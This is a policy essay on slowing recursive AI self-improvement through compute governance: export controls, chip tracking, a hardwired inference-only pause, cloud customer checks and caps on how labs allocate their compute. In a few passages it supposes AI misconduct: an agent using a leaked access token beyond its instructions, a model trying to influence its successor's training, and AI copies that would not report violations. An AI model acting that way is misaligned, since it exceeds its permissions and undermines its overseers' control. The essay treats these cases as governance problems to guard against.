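No ordinary sandbox can train a leading model. Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4.5 imply that training it took between 86 and 396 million chip-hours. The lower figure is over 30,000 times the chip time of the ten-round NanoGPT search, and a sandbox with eight GPUs would need more than 1,200 years to supply it. The chips in such a run must also exchange results constantly over fast connections, so a developer could not easily split the run across small rentals in different places. Chan and colleagues add that large runs need close monitoring, rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions, and that there is little data on how well AI can help with this.

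A sandbox can handle small training runs. In the mathematics task, each trial fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. An outsider with a hosted sandbox could therefore improve a small open model, or the tooling around a large one, without owning an accelerator. To turn a better pretraining method into a stronger leading model, the outsider would need a large cluster or a company willing to use the method on its own cluster. A company that already has a large cluster can search for better methods in sandboxes and use only the best ones in its next large run.

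The search stage is also harder to notice than a frontier training run. The 80 runs in a round of the NanoGPT search do not communicate with one another, so a developer could rent capacity for ten of them from each of eight providers. Each provider would see only ten short eight-GPU jobs that look like everyday machine learning. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, usually at one site or a few.

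## Controls on the making, sale and location of chips

A developer who spreads experiments over eight cloud providers may escape notice, but every experiment still runs on chips. Governments could act earlier, when chips are made and sold, by restricting who may buy accelerators, checking where the chips go, or deciding which kinds factories may make.

Sastry and colleagues gave the first full statement of this idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips from buyers, officials can count chips, and very few companies can make them.

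Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. The Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday write in *Mint* that one of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling one would be difficult. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

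The later stages of production may be even better places to apply controls. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, cites figures showing that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. They used a similar share of its advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, the step that makes the processors. A limit on packaging or high-bandwidth memory would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit on logic production could also affect phones and ordinary computers.

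### Export licences and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence and keeps a list of organisations that face special licence requirements. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the controls still apply after a chip is sold abroad, so a foreign company that resells one without permission also breaks American law. Nvidia is liable for a reseller's actions only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, but it is not allowed to ignore warning signs or deliberately avoid finding out. A few big distributors supply a large, scattered network of small resellers, and tracing every chip through it is not feasible.

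The rules were still changing in 2026. ChinaTalk's June podcast *Emergency Pod* discusses an emergency patch for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries, and a still-open gap involving foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). Enforcement is also weak. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology as of July 2026. They think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the bureau for fiscal year 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall.

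A 2026 indictment charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, of servers that had already left for China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. If the charges are true, even a physical inspection can fail. The charges do not show how many chips reach China this way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* names smuggling as one source of American chips for Chinese companies, but still describes China as short of chips. So the controls probably have some effect despite the smuggling.

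If the aim is to slow self-improvement, that effect falls mostly on the wrong companies. An American AI company needs no export licence to buy chips for an American data centre, and the best evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, an American company. Export controls may even give such companies slightly more hardware, because if memory and packaging limit total production, chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to other buyers.

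Controls on foreign buyers could still help indirectly, by making it safer for the leaders to slow down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow the Americans' path. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing the risks of automated AI research. But an export licence does not oblige an American company to use the time that way, and the company could just as well use it to get further ahead.

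Export law can also apply within the United States, though, through what lawyers call a deemed export. If a technology needs a licence to go abroad, the government can also require one before a foreign national in the United States may use it. In June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its model Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for everyone. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the letter dealt with access from other countries or by foreign nationals in the United States. A similar rule could affect an AI company's foreign researchers, but it would limit who does the research, not how much compute the company uses.

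In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how they regulate frontier AI. A government that wanted chips would have to regulate its own developers. This would put pressure mainly on countries that depend on others for chips. The United States, which has the most influence over the supply, would have to accept the same condition voluntarily.

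### Finding out where the chips are

A chip registry is a central record of serial numbers, owners and locations. BIS has no such registry. It has licence applications and export filings, which show what companies have shipped but not which chips are in a given building today. With a registry, an inspector could compare the chips in a data centre with the chips the registry lists there.

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to check. Inspectors can visit and read serial numbers, which is effective but expensive. After the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the servers work and to verify their guides' identities. Inspectors can also direct a live video tour, which is cheaper but easier to fake, especially with AI-generated video.

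BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner had secretly sold 5% of its chips, 50 random requests would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. This would disrupt data centres only slightly, because they already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year. But the embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a forged chip.

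The cheapest continuous check on a chip's location measures how quickly the chip replies to a message. Many AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key, so a trusted server can send a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer correctly. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the signal takes five milliseconds to travel there and back, the chip can be at most 500 km away, and several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

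An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Two other risks are more worrying. A fast private connection can make a distant chip look closer than it would over the ordinary internet, and an attacker might take over one of the trusted servers. The method also cannot find a chip still in a warehouse. A rough prototype exists for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

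The Chip Security Act would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Because the bill covers only exports, the government would learn nothing new about the chips that American companies use at home. A domestic registry would matter more for slowing recursive self-improvement, because a government would need to know who has chips before it could ration or retire them.

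### Limits built into the chip

A location check only reports where a chip is, but the same kind of hardware could also restrict what the chip does. It could stop the chip from working unless the owner regularly renewed a digital licence, or limit how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Slower connections would slow a training run on tens of thousands of chips because, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every GPU has to share its results with all the others before the next training step can start.

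A speed limit on connections between chips would have little effect on a trial run on a single GPU, and a system that runs an AI researcher needs far fewer connected chips than a frontier training run. The limit would therefore slow the last step of self-improvement, training the next leading model, but leave the search for ideas mostly unaffected. It would also be hard to apply to existing chips, because they lack the new hardware and their owners can refuse to install new firmware.

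New chips are easier to control because inspectors can check them at the factory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this measure alongside restricting lithography machines and materials, limiting the number of chips a factory makes, and allowing only authorised designs. Satellite images and electricity use could confirm that a closed factory stayed closed. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that stopping the production of AI chips would be simple because only a small number of suppliers would need monitoring. Monitoring them probably would be simple, but the suppliers and their governments would have to give up an enormous business.

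### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, published a working paper on a compromise in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models but keep making chips that can run existing ones. As these inference-only chips became available, countries would phase out the old training-capable ones. The researchers call this a "hardwired" pause and think it could last about ten years.

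Training a model requires operations that using it to answer questions, known as inference, does not. During inference, the chip combines the input with the model's weights, layer by layer, and leaves the weights unchanged. Training starts the same way, but the chip then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, using many intermediate results from the first pass, and finally changes the weights. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference needs. It could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

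A designer cannot just leave out the part of the chip that does the training, because the backward pass used in training, like running a model, is mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. The safest solution is to make the weights unchangeable. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1 by the Toronto startup Taalas. Its circuits permanently encode the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody has published an independent test. However, the HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model, so it still allows a little fine-tuning.

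Chips like this have so far been a risky purchase, because a better model soon replaces the one in the silicon. A pause on new models would make them much more attractive. More flexible designs would be easier to sell today but also easier to misuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably adapt some existing inference chips for training without much effort, and mentions a blog post in which someone does this with Amazon's Inferentia. Chips made for use during a pause would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training. The paper estimates that arranging to manufacture them would take one to four years.

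The main argument that these controls could be enforced is that frontier training is too large to hide easily. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone cheating would have to hide a similar number of chips or disguise the training as ordinary inference for months. Chips are also expensive enough to leave sales and tax records, which would help governments find the existing stock. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

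Pausing chip production also has an advantage over pausing training alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if the number of chips keeps growing during a pause, a country that secretly resumes training can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. Under a hardwired pause, training-capable compute would stop growing and then shrink. *AI Breakout Time* proposes designing a pause around the time a country would need to build a dangerous system after breaking the agreement, as negotiators did for nuclear weapons in the 2015 Iran deal. Retiring old chips would lengthen that time considerably, because the country would have to replace them first.

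### What the pause would do to AI research

Holliday says that recursive self-improvement "through training of new models wouldn't be feasible on inference-only chips". This seems right if the chips work as intended, but self-improvement could continue on the old chips for some time.

If chip production stopped, most existing chips would still have years of use left. The stock at leading companies has roughly tripled every year, and at that rate two-thirds of it is less than a year old. But companies would quickly fall behind the old trend, with a third of the training-capable compute they had expected after one year and a ninth after two.

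Companies could also free some of their old chips by moving customers to the new ones. By Epoch AI's figures for 2024, OpenAI would have had up to 36% more compute for research if it had moved all its inference to other hardware and kept the chips. A hardwired pause could therefore briefly speed up the research it is meant to stop, unless governments retired the old chips or checked their use from the start (see "Limits on how AI companies use their own compute"). The proposal includes checks that existing chips are not being used for training, but Fithian concedes that the tools are still under development.

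Small experiments are much harder to detect than the training of a model like Astra. The NanoGPT search by Si and colleagues took at most about a hundred-thousandth of the chip time that Fithian's figures imply for Astra. A few hundred unregistered chips could run many such searches. But the gains would stay limited unless someone could apply them in a large training run.

In the meantime, inference-only chips would make it cheaper to run AI systems that do research. Taalas says the HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so the shortages that limit today's accelerators would not limit its production. The HC1 runs a small model, which does not prove that larger ones can run on such chips. If they can, a pause might greatly increase AI research labour while reducing the compute for experiments.

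Suppose experiment compute falls to a tenth of its old level, AI does all the research, and the new chips allow ten times as many AI researchers to work. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, research effort would fall to a fifth of its old level if σ is 0.5, stay the same if σ is 1, and triple if σ is 2. The pause would still prevent anyone from training a new frontier model. But if σ is 2, a large collection of untried ideas would be available when the pause ended, or to a country that cheated.

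Governments could reduce this risk by letting factories put a model's weights into silicon only if the model has limits on its AI research skills, like those in Claude Fable 5. The limits would have to withstand clever prompts and adapters for as long as the chips remained in use. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These would need careful rules, because the self-improvement loop depends on experiments on how to train better models.

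### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed a treaty that would keep existing chips but place them under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

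Their draft forbids clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, 990 trillion operations a second. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to one another, or work together over a network. Two servers with eight H100s each, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need no monitoring. Adding a third in the same building would mean that all three had to be monitored.

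The draft also limits the total number of operations in a training run. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit at full speed. The times would double at 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

| Operations | Rule above this limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | 7 days |
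| 10^23 | No further training of an existing model | 73 days |
| 10^24 | No training at all | 2 years |

The limits on clusters and on training runs support each other, because someone with an unmonitored cluster would have to run it continuously for years to exceed the highest training limit. Some recent models have already exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. They insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's stock.

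But 16 H100s are enough for a good deal of AI research. They could complete the ten-round NanoGPT search in a week. Each trial used about a thousandth of the operations that would require approval, and all 800 together stayed just below that limit. The large language models that proposed the ideas could run in a monitored data centre, since the draft is designed to preserve access to current AI.

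Limits on compute would not stop improvements in algorithms, so the draft by Scher and colleagues also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Training runs that need approval could use only methods on an official list, and inspectors would check those runs for unfamiliar methods. Governments would use intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to find secret research. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

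AI systems that do research would make that kind of policing much harder. Governments can interview a few thousand experts, but a small group with a capable model might do research that used to require a large team, and copies of the model will not report violations as human employees might. The draft is also less clear about tooling, because its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" leaves out anything that does not change a model's weights, such as prompting. An agent that redesigns its own scaffold would fall outside that definition, though a more general clause against activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence might still cover it.

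Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before AI could do much of the work of AI research. They warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and would need more invasive measures than those in their draft. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may be close to this level, even though the company's staff still describe it mainly as an assistant.

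Inference can also make up for some of the training that the draft forbids. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training. A model trained with only 10^24, the highest limit in the draft, might achieve it by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at each answer. A lower limit would not remove the problem, because developers can apply the same techniques to the models they already have.

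## Controls on rented chips and hosted sandboxes

Developers can do research on accelerators that they rent by the hour from cloud companies. Export law forbids some of these developers to buy the chips, but a rule that covers only sales does not stop them from renting. Renting does give governments one advantage, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a chip keeps working for years after it is sold.

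### What a provider can see

To rent GPUs, a customer opens an account, picks a type of machine and a number of chips, and pays for the hours used. American providers have no common standard for sign-up information, but they normally ask for an email address and a payment method, according to industry comments in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The customer then gets an access key that lets a program start and stop machines, so an AI agent with the key can rent chips as easily as its owner can.

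The provider has to know how many chips an account uses and for how long, because it charges for them. It can also measure network traffic. It usually does not inspect the code or data on the rented machines, and customers with trade secrets would object if it did. Chip use and traffic are probably enough to recognise a frontier training run, but not to distinguish a short test of a new way to train language models from a biologist training an image classifier.

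A company that hosts sandboxes may see more of what its users do, because it manages the environment and may log the commands that run in it. But if it rents its chips from a larger cloud company, the larger company sees only one big customer, not the developers or agents using the sandboxes.

### Proposals to identify customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to keep records on their customers and report high-risk ones. The scheme would apply above a compute threshold, which would change over time to cover the developers of the most advanced models and exclude most others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other researchers, considers a broader role for providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, including whether providers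 could verify identities, classify workloads and record how much compute each customer uses.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that applied only to foreign customers. It would have required American providers to verify who these customers were, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer whose use of the service could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that the report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. A provider would have counted as knowing if it was aware that such training was highly probable. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* adds that the report would have included the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates,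 and the measures protecting the model's weights.

Commerce had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, and commenters raised most of the objections that came up later. Some thought malicious customers could get around any check. Most expected substantial costs, and some warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Commerce pointed out that attackers who lose one rented server can quickly find another, and that foreign resellers might not record who their customers are.

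The proposal has not become law, as far as public records show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that the training reports were based on. The identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order, so Commerce could perhaps still revive them.

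### Chips rented abroad

American policy has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not explicitly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as new data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

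For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had worked on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to remote use. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*). A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, was introduced by two House members in June and would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

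On 19 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for this purpose. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

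The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. It notes that a January 2025 rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

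Exporters must also find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. This improves on the 2024 proposal, under which a provider that asked its customers few questions would have had little to report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through an intermediary, so a Chinese company cannot escape it simply by renting from a reseller.

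The legal basis is less secure. BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. Senator McCormick's office (2025) published a statement that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. The bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule. Public comments close on 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and the rule may change after that.

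### Thousands of runs below the threshold

The 2023 executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for a single training run. One H100 running at full speed would need about 28 million hours to reach it. This threshold makes sense if the danger comes from a few enormous models, but it is a poor fit for recursive self-improvement because much of that work consists of small experiments.

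One trial in the NanoGPT search by Si and colleagues took at most about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, so more than eight million such trials would fit within the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer could test ideas on rented chips all year without any single run coming close to that threshold.

Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because to catch a single trial, the government would have to require a report on every job that cost about $5 to $10 in chip time, and reports about students' homework would overwhelm it. A threshold that rises with the largest models does not help much either, because the small trials then fall even further below it. Any limit on single runs is also hard to apply, since a provider may not know at the start how long a customer intends to keep training.

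The speed of reporting also matters. The full NanoGPT search would take less than a day and a half on 80 chips, so a provider that took all 15 days allowed by the 2024 proposal would report it nearly two weeks after it ended.

### Adding up each customer's use

A better approach is to count all of a customer's chip-hours over a year, whatever the size of the individual jobs. Providers already list these hours on their invoices. The table shows how many chips a customer could use, and at what cost, before reaching various annual limits, assuming H100s at full speed and the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour used earlier. At 50% utilisation, the number of chips and the cost would double.

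| Operations per year | H100s running all year | Rental cost | NanoGPT searches of 800 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3,200 | $42–84 million | 10,500 |
| 10^25 | 320 | $4.2–8.4 million | 1,050 |
| 10^24 | 32 | $420,000–840,000 | 105 |
| 10^22 | a third of one | $4,200–8,400 | 1 |

A limit of 10^22 would cover many student projects and start-ups. A limit of 10^24 or 10^25 would probably exempt most university groups and still cover someone who ran hundreds of searches. It would also cover drug companies, weather forecasters and anyone running a popular chatbot, because the total does not show what the chips were used for. Officials would have to ask, so exceeding the limit would justify a closer look but not cutting off access.

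The November rule already counts capacity in roughly this way for Chinese customers. It covers chips that run models as well as chips that train them, which matters because AI researchers need inference compute. But the limit still allows a lot of small-scale research, since 750 H100s running all year could complete almost two million NanoGPT trials.

Developers could get around a limit on total computing capacity by splitting work across data centres. The November rule adds up capacity within one data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s at each of five unconnected data centres, no site would exceed the limit, but together they could perform more than 10^26 operations a year. Using them for one large training run would be difficult, and sharing that workload might itself make the sites count as linked.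 The gap is therefore useful mainly for small, independent trials.

To close this gap, someone would have to combine records from all providers in a central register. The register would show how much compute each company was renting, and therefore something about its research plans. Providers could limit the loss of privacy by sending only a verified customer number and a monthly total. The register would still have to connect subsidiaries and shell companies to their real owners, and it would miss foreign providers that refused to take part. Commenters on the 2021 plan were concerned about how identity checks would fit with European and Californian privacy law.

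Exceptions for harmless uses again depend on what a provider can see. The November rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so a provider that cannot inspect the work has to rely largely on the customer's description of it.

### Sandboxes and agents as customers

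None of these proposals or rules appears to single out providers of hosted sandboxes or to treat an AI agent as a customer, but they may still cover those providers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 proposal covered anyone who offers processing, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. A hosted sandbox seems to fit this description well. Its provider might have argued that it sold a finished development platform instead of infrastructure, and some commenters had asked Commerce to exclude such platforms.

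Under the November rule, a sandbox company could count as an intermediary if it passed on computing power from a foreign data centre to a Chinese developer. But most sandboxes use few or no chips at a time, so a limit of 750 H100s will rarely affect them. If an agent rewrites its own scaffold in a sandbox without accelerators, the sandbox would add nothing to the count. The agent's inference would count only if it ran on chips the rule covers.

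The law has not so far needed to define agents as customers because someone else holds the account. If a company gives its agent an access key, the company is responsible for the bill and is the customer the provider has identified. This works less well if the agent exceeds its instructions. An agent that found an access token, like the one left in a code repository in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, might be able to use the services that the token opened, and the provider would see only a customer it had already identified.

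An identity check that required more than an email address and a working payment method could still stop an agent from opening its own account. To limit an agent's misuse of an existing account, a provider needs other tools, such as a spending limit that the agent cannot raise, keys that expire after a few hours, or an alert to the owner when chip use suddenly rises. These measures are cheap and do not require the provider to read anyone's code. They would also limit accidental overspending, so providers and their customers have reasons to adopt them without a law.

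### Whom rental controls reach

Foreign companies that cannot buy advanced chips are the easiest to restrict because they depend on rented hardware. Since November 2026, the United States has had a rule aimed at some of them. WilmerHale describes the rule as covering hardware exported to foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have identified that customer. Nvidia has also told customers that it will not sell to those who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's reporting in Mint. That policy still allows them to rent out up to half.

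Controls on rented chips could in principle also reach small developers, since many of them own no accelerators. But the American measures above focus on foreign customers or suspected foreign misuse, so they would do little about an American start-up that uses an American cloud for self-improvement research. A limit strict enough to restrain such a company would also restrict thousands of others doing ordinary work. The gain would probably be small, since even without the limit the start-up would lack the cluster needed to train a leading model.

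The leading companies matter most for recursive self-improvement, and they rent some of their chips. OpenAI's accounts for 2024 show billions of dollars of spending on cloud compute. Its providers knew who it was without a know-your-customer rule. A government could order them to limit the company's chip-hours, and they could do so almost immediately. They would have little reason to limit them voluntarily, because they would lose business from one of their largest customers. A limit on rentals would also give such a company another reason to build its own data centres, where no outside provider could cut it off.

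## Limits on how AI companies use their own compute

A company with its own data centres can move chips from serving customers to research without outside approval. To slow self-improvement there, a government would have to limit how the company uses the chips it already has. The most direct way is to cap the compute used for research, but a cap works only if outsiders can tell what the chips are being used for.

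Interest in such limits grew quickly in 2026. In late July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), which suggests some tools that the United States could use alone. The paper calls its proposals tentative and says they were the result of less than a week of work.

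### Four kinds of limit

The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including models that only a company's own staff use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues think this would need almost no preparation and regard it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

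A less drastic rule would set minimum shares of a company's compute for certain uses. For example, at least 70% might go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for all work that makes models more capable. The government would measure the companies' best models, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

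Another rule would limit which models companies may use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues' best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They would choose either this rule or the minimum shares, not both.

Ideally, they would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, over a coming period. The government would average the estimates and require every company to stay below a maximum. For illustration, they suppose that AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40%. With three leading companies, they translate this into a limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

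Three such companies would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and 51% after two years. A monthly limit would therefore have to become stricter if the slowdown lengthened the dangerous period, as it is intended to.

Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit would reward precautions such as choosing a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much compute, or withdrawing a model caught trying to influence the training of its successor. But the limit depends entirely on assessors' judgement about events that have never happened. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Shares of compute are a cruder measure of danger but much easier to check and to apply equally.

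### What the minimum shares would do

Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute to make its models more capable (an invented figure). The 70% and 25% minimums would leave 5% for this work, one-twelfth as much. Training, experiments and AI researchers would all have to share that 5%, so the company could not make up for lost experiments by running more AI researchers.

The real cut would probably be smaller. Lifland and colleagues assume that safety research also improves capabilities, adding the same benefit as another 5% of compute. The company would then have the equivalent of 10% left, which is a sixfold cut.

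If this company owned a million chips, its 5% would be about 440 million chip-hours a year. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took at least 290 to 440 million chip-hours, so one such run would use at least two-thirds of the company's yearly allowance, and perhaps all of it. At 60%, the company would have had enough compute for about 12 to 18 such runs a year.

The company would have to choose between large training runs and large numbers of AI researchers, but it could still easily test ideas on tiny models. If the training run used only two-thirds of the allowance, the rest would cover about 40 million trials of the size used in the NanoGPT search by Si and colleagues.

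A limit on the share of compute a company can use for a given purpose also loosens as the company grows. If its stock of chips triples every year, 5% of the stock will exceed 60% of the original stock after a little over two years. A limit on the number of chip-hours would avoid this, though it would restrict the company with the most chips the most.

Meeting the 70% minimum would change a company's business. Inference was only about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's figures. To reach 70% on the same hardware, the company would have had to sell more than two and a half times as much inference, perhaps at lower prices. Still, it would earn money from the extra capacity, which it would not if the chips sat idle. That income matters because AI companies have promised to pay for hardware years ahead. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress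 Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The piece presents these commitments as a strong incentive against any pause, but they are a weaker incentive against a rule that lets the company keep selling inference.

### What auditors would have to check

Enforcing any of these limits requires knowing how a company uses its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors must confirm that the chips they can see do what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other chips for something else. Even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as a nine-month wait, needs both checks, because a company could break it on hidden chips.

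*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for tracking and disclosing how an AI company uses its compute. The company would keep a database of every job it runs, including the chip type and chip-hours. Records of research jobs would also include the code and data, and records of running models would include the account that used the model and usually the text of the exchange. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories with the help of AI, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

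Their example of a disclosure, for an imaginary company without a cap, looks like this.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The share of chips that sit idle is larger than the 5% that the strictest minimum shares would leave for capability research. A company could therefore double its research by reporting busy chips as spares or as under repair, without changing any other number. Auditors would need an independent measure of which chips were running, such as electricity use.

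Customer accounts are not a reliable way to separate customers from researchers, because a company could do research through an outside account, pay another firm to do it, or use a competitor's model. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, so auditors could not read them afterwards.

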